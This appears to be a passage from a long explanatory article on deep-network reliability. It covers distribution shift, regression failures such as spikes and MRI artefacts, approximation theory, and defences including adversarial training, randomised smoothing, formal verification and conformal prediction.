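| CIFAR-10 to a replication of it | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to Recht and colleagues' replication | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images to later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with random noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour methods and other classical classifiers lie on the same line as deep networks. Training longer or on more data of the same kind only moves a model along the line. Under these shifts, deep networks lose accuracy as gradually as the classical methods do.

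Miller and colleagues prove that such a line appears in a simple model. The two classes are round clouds of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For linear classifiers chosen without knowledge of that direction, the shift multiplies the converted accuracy by about α/γ. If this ratio is 0.7, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to 91.9%, and one of 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

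The random movement has little effect when d is large, just as random shifts of many inputs mostly cancel in a linear model. But if an adversary who knows the weights chooses the direction, the regular pattern can disappear.

The model also explains why random noise is an exception. Images vary far more in some directions than in others, and adding equal noise in every direction changes those proportions. When Miller and colleagues added noise that varied in the same way as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

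### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between how accurately models classified breast tissue slides from the training hospitals and how accurately they classified slides from a new hospital. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and artificially varying the training images more strongly reduced the spread but did not remove it.

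Models with higher ordinary test scores can even perform worse when the data shift. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern on several datasets. In such cases, a team that picks the model with the best ordinary test score will miss the models that work best after the shift.

Networks with higher accuracy before a shift in the data usually have higher accuracy after it too. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy labels can be enough to break this relation when the inputs also contain irrelevant features. One of their experiments used digits whose colour partly predicted the label. When networks fitted the noisy labels exactly, higher accuracy before the shift went with lower accuracy after it. The usual relation held when training stopped early or the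 labels had no noise.

An average score can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of similar examples on which models with higher accuracy on the original data no longer did better. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average there was high. An algorithm picked these groups by looking for failures, so they don't show how common the problem is, but a group as large as 75% of patients is too big to dismiss as a few odd cases.

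*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks show a linear relationship between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on shifted data because they leave out shifts that make a shortcut reduce accuracy. If so, the many good linear fits partly reflect which shifts researchers chose to test.

### What larger datasets change

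Pretraining on more varied images usually raises accuracy both before and after a shift, as the ObjectNet scores above show, but it doesn't always lift a model above the line. In Miller and colleagues' tests, networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images but followed a different line for wildlife photographs. Two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, were slightly above the CIFAR-10 line without training on that dataset.

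CLIP models handle changes of style particularly well. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same design but different training data. All four failed on fewer than 10% of a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Across the paper's other tests, careful selection of the training data mattered more than the amount.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that backgrounds cause errors of about 30% to 33% in some of the largest CLIP models when the scale changes, and that models trained on curated data rely less on the background. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that CLIP models were unusually sensitive to random noise and traced this to the constants used to rescale pixel values before training. Using other constants made the models more robust.

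Training a network to withstand one kind of change may not help it withstand another. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested a CLIP model trained to resist deliberate attacks and found that it usually did worse than the ordinary model on natural variation.

### Can a user tell in advance?

Accuracy tends to fall by a consistent amount when a shift makes images somewhat harder but leaves the useful cues in place, as with a replicated test set or fog. It can collapse when the shift removes or reverses a cue that the network depends on, such as the hospital where an image was taken or the background behind an object. To predict which will happen, a user has to know what will change and which cues the network relies on.

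The line helps only after someone has tested several models on labelled data from the new source. Without labels, a user can still measure how often two networks agree. Baek and colleagues, as described in *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), found that when accuracy follows a line, agreement does too, so a user can estimate the new accuracy from unlabelled images. But *Accuracy on the Curve* also found that when the data contained a strong shortcut, agreement was higher than the line for accuracy would suggest. This is probably because networks with the same shortcut make the same mistakes. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared several methods of predicting accuracy and found that they also failed when groups in the data differed by a strong shortcut.

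Kumar's method can expose a shortcut before deployment, but only if the training data contain exceptions to it. If a cue and the label always occur together, the data cannot be used to separate them, just as they could not be used to separate the two equal inputs. The user then needs outside knowledge or examples from another source.

Even X-rays from a single hospital can contain such a cue. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency X-rays from ward X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

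## What happens when a deep network is used for regression?

Many extreme failures become milder when a deep network is used for regression, but they do not all disappear, which means classification can't be their only cause. A classifier has to call a photograph either a cat or a dog, so somewhere a tiny change in the image must reverse the answer. Predicting a number does not require such a jump, but a regression network can still produce a spike between two correct predictions or add a nonexistent detail to a medical scan.

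### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

The best-known theorem about networks concerns regression. Alfke, Baines and colleagues (2019), in *The Oracle of DLphi*, state a general version of results by Cybenko and Hornik. Take networks with at least two layers whose activation function, the fixed function inside each neuron, is continuous and not a polynomial. Take any function f of d inputs between 0 and 1 whose squared values have a finite average. Then for every ε above 0, however small, some network Φ satisfies

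√(average of (f(x) − Φ(x))² over all inputs) < ε

For a smooth function of one input, joining the dots proves this directly. If s₁, s₂, … are the slopes of the segments and h is their width, the joined segments equal

f(0) + s₁ × ReLU(x) + (s₂ − s₁) × ReLU(x − h) + (s₃ − s₂) × ReLU(x − 2h) + …

Each neuron bends the line at one point, so ten neurons are enough for eleven points, and the h²/8 bound limits the error.

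Newer results also give the required network size. If f has d inputs and α continuous derivatives, ReLU networks with n nonzero weights can reach an error that shrinks like n^(−α/d), which is essentially the best possible rate. With eight inputs, using ten times as many weights divides the error by only 1.8 if f has two derivatives, but by 100 if it has 16. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, add that this rate requires at least about α/(2d) layers. They also cite proofs that networks can approximate solutions of some equations with very many inputs without the curse of dimensionality.

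These results prove that good weights exist, but not that training finds them. Petersen and Zech divide the theory of deep learning according to three sources of error: the limits of what a network can represent, imperfect optimisation, and having only a finite sample. The universal approximation theorem covers only the first. Somebody who knows f at evenly spaced points can write down the weights using the formula above, whereas gradient descent starts from random weights and is limited to the available samples.

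*The Oracle of DLphi* is a joke about this kind of theorem. It proves that a ReLU network can almost always predict labels from training data that have nothing to do with them. The proof is correct, but the method needs uncountably many training examples. Alfke and colleagues say the paper is mostly humorous but illustrates the danger of applying mathematical theory blindly.

### Trained networks against polynomials

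In *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, Adcock and Dexter (2020) measured how close training comes to what the theory allows. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on noiseless samples of known functions, usually up to about 1,000 samples, and repeated each test with 20 random sets of samples.

They compared the networks with compressed sensing, which here fits a combination of about 3,000 candidate polynomials. Like lasso, it keeps the (weighted) sum of the coefficients' absolute values small, so that a few polynomials account for most of the fit. The table shows typical results.

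| Function | Inputs | Polynomials | Best networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very smooth | 8 | Nearly 8 correct digits | 3 correct digits |
| Less smooth, with inputs of unequal importance | 8 | Relative error of about 0.02 | About a fifth of that error |
| Step from 0 to 1 | 2 or 4 | Error does not converge to 0 | At most 2 correct digits |

The first row is surprising because, in theory, networks can match the polynomials on such a function. Part of the shortfall comes from the stopping rule, which ended training for most networks at a mean squared error of 5 × 10⁻⁷, or a typical error of 0.0007. But even with higher numerical precision and a far stricter rule, networks seldom got beyond four digits of accuracy. The comparison also favours the polynomials a little, since Adcock and Dexter set the permitted misfit using the function's true coefficients, which a user wouldn't know.

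The step function is what a classifier has to learn, and in theory it is easy. With one input, the network

ReLU(x/ε) − ReLU(x/ε − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 over a width of ε and has only five nonzero weights and biases. Its typical error is about √ε, so three correct digits require an ε of about one in a million and weights of about a million. The trained networks started with weights near zero, and their weights never grew large enough to reach such accuracy.

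Some networks also failed badly between the samples. One with 20 hidden layers of 200 neurons matched its noiseless training data to the required tolerance but had a narrow spike near x = 0.2334. Networks with 800 neurons per layer had several spikes. Runge's polynomials are also inaccurate between the points they fit, but a formula predicts their errors, which occur near the ends of the interval. Nobody has a comparable formula for the networks' spikes.

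Adcock and Dexter prove that a different training procedure can close the gap on very smooth functions. They design a network that imitates polynomials and train it with a procedure modeled on compressed sensing. The resulting network has the same guarantee as compressed sensing, but also the same weakness on functions with jumps. The ordinary networks had no guarantee but worked to some extent on both kinds of function. The study covers only one family of networks, and other designs might do better.

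### When the samples cannot reveal the function

The polynomial method recovered almost eight digits of the very smooth function from the samples, so they contained enough information. Grohs and Voigtlaender show that for other functions no method could succeed, however well it was trained.

Three ReLU neurons are enough to build a spike of height 1 at a point a:

1,000 × (ReLU(x − a + 0.001) − 2 × ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − 0.001))

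This function is zero except within 0.001 of a. If the samples are 0.01 apart, the spike fits between two of them, and the data are the same as for a function that is zero everywhere. Any method must return the same answer for both functions, so for one of them it is wrong by at least 0.5 at a. When there are many inputs, adding samples shrinks the gaps slowly. With eight inputs, a grid of 100 million samples still has gaps of about 0.1.

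Grohs and Voigtlaender turn this into a theorem about the set of all functions that networks with n nonzero weights can approximate to within n^(−α). The table shows what is needed to halve the error, ignoring constants, when α is 8, there are eight inputs, and the networks have up to three layers and weights of limited size.

| Goal | What has to grow | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| A better network exists | Number of weights | 1.09 |
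| Smaller typical (root mean squared) error from samples | Number of samples | At most about 4.8 |
| Smaller largest error from samples | Number of samples | 512 |

*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) uses "theory-to-practice gap" to mean the difference between how fast the error could shrink in theory and how fast it can shrink when a method has only the available information. Polynomials don't have this gap. For functions that polynomials of degree n approximate to within n^(−8), again with eight inputs, halving the largest error takes about twice as many coefficients and twice as many samples. The samples are enough to determine a low-degree polynomial because it can't produce a narrow spike.

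For networks, making α larger hardly helps. The largest error cannot shrink faster than m^(−1/d), where m is the number of samples and d is the number of input variables. With eight input variables, guaranteeing a largest error of 0.1 therefore takes on the order of 100 million samples. The guarantee for the typical error is much better because a narrow spike affects few inputs. But we can't infer much about the error on a particular input from a small typical error, just as we can't from a test score.

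This is a worst-case result, and it assumes that the user knows only that some network approximates the function well. Someone who also knows that the function is smooth can rule out the spikes and use a classical method. Grohs and Voigtlaender advise against deep learning when a problem requires high accuracy everywhere and the user has no such extra knowledge. They find that standard regularisation, such as penalising large weights, doesn't remove the gap.

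### Artefacts in medical scans

Medical image reconstruction is a regression task with thousands of outputs, one for each pixel. An MRI scanner measures Fourier coefficients, which describe how strongly waves of different widths and directions occur in the image. Hospitals can shorten the scan by measuring only some of the coefficients, for instance a third. Many images then fit the measurements, and a reconstruction method has to output one of them.

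Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT, which reconstructs an image from X-ray measurements. If x is the true image, y its measurements and A the rule that turns images into measurements, they looked for a small change r to the image that maximises

½ × (size of f(y + Ar) − f(y))² − (λ/2) × (size of r)²

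where f is the network and λ controls how strongly large changes count against the result. They also added small visible details, such as letters and card symbols, and varied the number of measurements.

| Network | Almost invisible change | Added details | More measurements than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Image improves |
| AUTOMAP (MRI) | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Not possible with this design |
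| MRI-VN | Severe artefacts | Partly lost | No further improvement |
| Med 50 (CT) | Moderately unstable, with clear artefacts | – | Image gets worse |
| DAGAN (MRI) | – | Heavily blurred | Image gets worse |
| Ell 50 (CT) | – | Vanish completely | Image gets worse |

Ell 50 had trained only on pictures of ellipses, which is probably why letters and symbols vanished from its output. Deep MRI and AUTOMAP had not trained on such symbols either, yet both preserved them, so a network's stability against one kind of change is weak evidence of its stability against another.

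The largest changes distorted Deep MRI's image so badly that a doctor would reject it. The smallest changes produced artefacts that could pass for real anatomy, which is arguably worse. With AUTOMAP, the result resembled ordinary scanner noise, and a small heart the researchers had drawn into the brain image gradually disappeared.

Antun and colleagues stress that reconstruction, unlike classification, can be done without such instability. Some accurate reconstruction methods produce output that depends continuously on the measurements, and the compressed-sensing method used for comparison was hardly affected by the same changes. They also note that harmful changes may be rare in practice, and that only large statistical tests of each network could settle this.

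### Are the classical methods really more stable?

A weakness of their comparison is that they designed each change to damage a particular network and then applied the same change to the classical method. Similarly, images altered to attack one classifier usually do less harm to a very different one.

Genzel, Macdonald and März made the comparison fairer by searching for the worst change to the measurements separately for each method. Their classical method was total-variation minimisation, which prefers images with few changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels and has proven stability guarantees. In tests that included real MRI data, standard networks trained without any special defence were about as robust as this method. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, a review, describes a study by Darestani and colleagues in which classical methods based on sums of absolute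 values were also sensitive to small changes, and the networks were more robust.

With any method, some of the sensitivity comes from the missing measurements. Suppose two plausible images differ by a detail of size 1, but their measurements differ by only 0.01. A method that gets both right must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 100, just as fitting two nearby training points with different targets requires a large one. A more stable method would have to blur the detail or leave it out. Classical methods generally do this by favoring simple images, while a network learns from its training images which details are likely.

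A network can also add a detail that isn't there. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, another review, explains that these hallucinations arise when several images fit the measurements, and become more likely with fewer measurements. It concludes that no method can be perfectly accurate, perfectly stable and free of hallucinations at once, and recommends similar caution with networks and conventional ways of speeding up scans.

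The experiments by Genzel and colleagues therefore weaken the claim that deep learning *typically* makes reconstruction unstable, but they don't contradict the failures of the particular networks that Antun and colleagues tested. Together, the studies suggest that instability depends heavily on the individual network and how it was trained, and that a user has to attack a network to learn whether it is unstable.

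### Stable networks that no algorithm can compute

Gradient descent sometimes fails to find a stable classifier even when one exists. In 2022, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved that for some reconstruction problems a stable and accurate network exists, but that no training algorithm, including gradient descent, can reliably compute it.

A small example illustrates how this can happen. Suppose a method has to find two numbers, z₁ and z₂, that satisfy

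z₁ + (1 + a) × z₂ = y

with |z₁| + |z₂| as small as possible, where the measurement y lies between 1 and 2. If a is slightly above 0, the answer is z₁ = 0 and z₂ = y/(1 + a). If a is slightly below 0, it is z₁ = y and z₂ = 0. For any fixed a, the answer is a simple, stable function of y, and a tiny network can compute it. But an algorithm that has to build this network receives a only to a limited number of digits. If all those digits are zero, it can't tell which of the two networks to build. Asking for more digits doesn't solve the problem, because the algorithm has to stop at some point and the next digit could still decide the matter.

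The theorem gives more precise limits on how accurate a computed network can be. For any whole number K above 2, there are problems where an algorithm can produce a network with K − 2 correct digits from a limited number of training examples, but K − 1 digits can take arbitrarily many. On these problems, no algorithm, even one that uses random numbers, can produce K correct digits with a probability above one half. This limit would hardly matter to a doctor if K is 10, but if K is 3, only one or two digits are reliable.

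Grohs and Voigtlaender object, in a comment on earlier work of this kind, that no algorithm that receives inexact data can solve these problems, whether or not it uses a network. The objection is fair, since the example above would defeat a classical solver too. The theorem still rules out the inference that, because a stable network exists, better training will find it. Colbrook and colleagues also give conditions under which an algorithm *can* compute stable networks, and they construct such networks for image reconstruction.

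### Straight lines beyond the data

The output of a ReLU network with one input is a straight line beyond its last bend. In a classifier this drives the confidence towards 100%, but in regression the prediction continues at a constant slope.

The earlier curve y = x²/100 has training points at x = 1, 2, …, 20. If a ReLU network joins these points exactly and has no further bends, its last segment has a slope of 0.39.

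| x | True y | Least-squares line | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 3.43 | 4 |
| 40 | 16 | 7.63 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 20.23 | 35.2 |

The network does better than the line because it follows the curve's slope at the edge of the data, but at x = 100 it is still wrong by about 65. A network trained in the ordinary way could have a different slope there, since the data don't determine it.

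In 2021, Xu and colleagues showed that trained ReLU networks with many inputs quickly become nearly linear along any straight path away from the origin, so they can't extrapolate most curved functions. If the true function is linear and the training data cover enough directions, a network can learn to extrapolate it correctly. Their proofs apply to very wide networks that behave almost like linear models during training.

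This failure is graceful in one sense, because the error grows gradually, whereas a high-degree polynomial can go wrong much faster outside its data. But the network gives no prediction interval, and its user may not know that it is in effect extrapolating along a straight line. Hartmann and Richter see this as a general difference between statistics and deep learning. In statistics, somebody chooses the model or its assumptions before drawing conclusions, while deep learning largely leaves that choice to the algorithm.

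### Forecasting hurricanes stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting provides an example of this in a large network. In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of FourCastNet, a global weather forecasting network, on records from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. For another, they removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3, 4 or 5, the strongest hurricanes and typhoons. For a third, they removed these storms only in the North Atlantic, and for a fourth, only in the western Pacific. They then tested all the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

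The versions forecast global weather about equally well. But the one trained without any strong storms could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. The versions that lacked strong storms in only one ocean region could forecast them there with some skill, presumably because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

The researchers controlled exactly what was missing from the training data, so they could test two kinds of unfamiliar input separately: a strong storm in a new place and a storm stronger than any the network had been trained on. The network handled the new place to some extent but not the new strength. Its overall accuracy did not reveal this failure because the strongest storms are too rare to affect a global average much. The study covers only one network design, though Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply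 to others that learn in a similar way.

### How much of the extreme behaviour remains?

A continuous output makes failures somewhat less extreme. If a small change moves a network's score from 0.01 to −0.01, a classifier that uses the sign of the score reverses its answer, while a regression network's prediction changes by only 0.02. Peng and Yang's attack on their fuel-economy network at least doubled its error, which is serious but far milder than an image classifier's fall to 0% accuracy. The comparison is rough because the fuel-economy network had only two inputs.

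Regression networks with many inputs or outputs can still fail in extreme ways, as the reconstructed scans show. Some of that fragility comes from the problem itself, because classical methods are also sensitive to attacks aimed directly at them. The spikes that Adcock and Dexter found are harder to explain this way, because those networks had noiseless data and no adversary, and they still went wrong between samples they had fitted closely.

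A deep network can fail without warning whether it outputs a label or a number. An ordinary regression network returns a prediction without an interval, so its forecast for an unprecedented storm looks as certain as its forecast for a mild afternoon.

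## What guarantees can be had without a full theory?

A user can get some guarantees about a network without knowing why it works. Formal verification can prove that no input in a stated region gets a wrong answer. Conformal prediction can give almost any model an error rate that holds on average. Adversarial training, the best-studied defence, comes with no proof, but it has produced the most robust image classifiers on the standard leaderboard.

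### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of the largest L(f(x + δ), y) among all permitted changes δ

Here f is the network with weights θ, L is the loss, y is the correct label of image x, and δ may shift each pixel value by at most, say, 8/255. This is called a min-max problem because an attacker maximises the loss while training minimises it. There is no simple formula for the worst δ, so the training program has to search for it.

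Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a common search method called projected gradient descent. It starts from a random permitted change and moves every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original, and repeats both steps ten times. The search makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

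The search can miss the worst change, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee that the network will withstand attack. Researchers therefore attack the finished network again, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores every network with the same set of attacks, AutoAttack. In an early copy of the leaderboard, four published defences kept less than 2% of their accuracy under AutoAttack, and one of them fell from 91.03% to 0.00%.

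The highest score that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports from the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 is 75.28%, for a network called MeanSparse.

| Network (CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255) | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Early adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best on the leaderboard in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
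| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% |

Progress has slowed, and Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict where it will end. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million computer-generated images. One of the formulas they fitted is, for perfectly realistic images,

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. However large N and D become, the loss cannot fall below E. Converted into accuracy, this gives a ceiling near 90%. Reaching human-level robustness, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their best network needed a little over 10^21. An extrapolation over nearly nine powers of ten is fragile, and it covers only one family of networks and one way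 of training them.

The ceiling may come partly from the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong and judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the image unclear or like another class. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average score would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This agreement is suggestive, but the study was small, and the attacks were designed to fool that network rather than people. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

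The September 2026 preprint *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 for a network that uses randomness when it classifies and had no adversarial training. The attack averaged over 20 random draws to find a useful direction. The scores in the table come from a different protocol, so this result isn't a clear record. Randomness can also hide a weakness from an attack without removing it, so independent attacks are especially important here.

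Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. MeanSparse gets 6.4% of them wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison. Part of that difference comes from the design, since ordinary networks of a similar type still get about 4% to 5% wrong. Bunzel could match 41 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same design, and the robust ones were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate. On ImageNet the average gap was 8.5 points, even though the permitted changes were only half as large.

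### Randomised smoothing

In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a guarantee that holds for a classifier of any size or design. The method adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value of an image, classifies the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The final answer is the class predicted most often.

Suppose "cat" wins a share p of the votes, where p is more than one half, and an attacker shifts the image by a Euclidean distance r. Here p is the fraction of noisy copies that fall in the region where the classifier outputs "cat". It doesn't determine the region's shape, so to get a guarantee we have to assume the worst possible shape.

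The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, shows that the worst region has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, with "cat" on the side that the attacker is leaving. Only the noise along the shift then matters, and this is a single normal variable. For the "cat" side to contain a share p of the noisy copies, the boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original image. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 means that 99% of a normal variable's values lie below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.

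When the shifted image reaches the boundary, exactly half of its noisy copies lie on each side. Until then, "cat" keeps its majority. The vote therefore cannot change within

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58 for p = 0.99 and 0.32 for p = 0.9.

In practice, we have to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, we can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. This is the largest radius we can get with this much noise and this many copies, and it takes 100,000 runs of the network for one image. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the images harder to classify, so p tends to fall.

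A radius of 0.58 is small for an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an attacker who shifts all of them equally can move each by only 2.7/255 before leaving the guaranteed region. Shifting each by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74. To guarantee that radius with p = 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.75, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would leave little of the picture visible.

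Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee of a given radius. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reached 71% by first removing the added noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. But ImageNet images usually have 150,528 pixel values, so if all of them change equally, a radius of 0.5 allows each to change by only 0.33/255, less than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The guarantee also covers much larger changes to a few pixels.

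### Formal verification

Formal verification calculates what a network can output for every input in a region, without random sampling. It produces a proof, a counterexample, or no answer within the time limit.

A network with two neurons shows how this works. Suppose the first neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) and the second computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1). At the input (3, 4), their outputs are 1 and 0. The network classifies an input as "safe" if the two outputs sum to more than 0.8. We want to prove that the classification stays "safe" when x₁ and x₂ each change by up to 0.1.

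The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest values each neuron could take, layer by layer. The first neuron's output lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and the second's between 0 and 0.2. Their sum is therefore at least 0.7, which is too low to prove the guarantee. The bound is too pessimistic because it treats the neurons as independent. Low x₁ and high x₂ make the first neuron lowest, but they also make the second highest.

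Linear bound propagation keeps track of that connection. For any number z and any slope a between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least a × z. With a = 1, the second neuron's output is at least x₂ − x₁ − 1. Adding the first neuron's 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, which is always positive here, gives

sum ≥ x₁ − 2

Since x₁ is at least 2.9, the sum is at least 0.9, which proves the answer safe. A slope of 0 would have given 0.7 again, so the bound depends on the slope chosen. Modern tools automatically adjust the slopes of all the uncertain neurons to get the best bound.

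If the bound is still too loose, the tool can split the problem into two cases, one where an uncertain neuron is on and one where it is off, so that the neuron is exactly linear in each. This method, called branch and bound, gives an exact answer if it runs long enough. But 300 uncertain neurons allow up to 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations, so the tool has to rule out most of them in large groups.

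### From aircraft collisions to image networks

In 2017, Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to prove properties of ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proof covers a whole region of possible encounters rather than just small changes to test examples.

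Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools have now solved all 186 standard ACAS Xu tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The table shows results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

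| Networks | Parameters | Tasks solved | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times as large as the vision transformers, yet the tool solved all the VGG-16 tasks. Some of those tasks change only a single pixel, which leaves far fewer neurons uncertain, while the transformer tasks let every pixel value change by 1/255. Transformers also use operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

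To get useful certified accuracy, developers usually have to train a network to be easy to verify. The competition included some of the best networks of this kind. Their developers had already checked each one on all 10,000 test images, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Data and permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
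| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

At 8/255, the certified 35.49% is less than half of MeanSparse's 75.28%, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the share of images with a proof that no attack works, and the second is the share for which the known attacks failed. Few users would choose the certified network for its proof, because it gets 42.81% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 6.4% for MeanSparse.

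A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, while the winner proved 123. This result is hard to check with the benchmark because its designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples. The organisers want the tools to eventually produce proofs that others can check, which would largely solve this problem.

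### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues developed, guarantees how often a set of answers contains the right one. It works with any model, however bad, and needs only some labelled examples not used in training.

Suppose we have 999 such calibration examples and want to be right 95% of the time. We choose a score that is high when the model does badly on an example. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct label. We compute the score of every calibration example and take the 950th smallest as the threshold. For a new image, we return every label whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

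If the threshold is 0.85, for example, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A network that gives three labels probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 would return the first two. An uncertain network returns more labels, so a large set is a warning.

The guarantee follows from exchangeability, which means that every order of the 1,000 examples (999 old and one new) is equally likely. This is true if they all come independently from the same source. The correct label's score for the new example is then equally likely to be the smallest of the 1,000 scores, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The set contains the correct label whenever this score is among the 950 smallest, so

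probability that the set contains the correct label = 950/1,000 = 95%

Tied scores can only raise the probability. With n calibration examples, the general rule is to use the score at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.

This 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new examples. With any one set of 999 calibration examples, the true coverage will usually lie between about 93.6% and 96.3%. Collecting more calibration examples narrows this range.

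A more serious limit is that the guarantee also averages over easy and hard inputs. Suppose 90% of a hospital's scans are easy and 10% are hard. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 99% of the easy scans and only 59% of the hard ones, the overall coverage is still 95%. The hospital can calibrate known groups separately if it has enough examples of each, but it can't do this for every possible scan. Lei and Wasserman proved in 2014 that, for continuous inputs, an interval guaranteed to have the stated coverage at each input for any data distribution must be infinitely wide on average.

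The guarantee also no longer holds when the source of the data changes, because the new example is not exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose a model predicts a number and its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Calibration gives a margin of about ±1.96. If a new scanner doubles the size of the errors, the same margin contains the right answer only 67% of the time instead of 95%, and the method's output doesn't show the drop.

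Conformal methods can also extend verification to networks too large for an exact proof. Two of the tools in the competition can use them to estimate the range of a network's outputs, but the resulting guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

### How these guarantees compare with those for regression

Conformal prediction is the closest substitute for the prediction interval from straight-line regression. The regression interval has 95% coverage at each position x₀ if the true relation is a straight line and the errors are normal. The conformal interval needs neither condition, but its 95% coverage holds only on average over inputs like the calibration examples.

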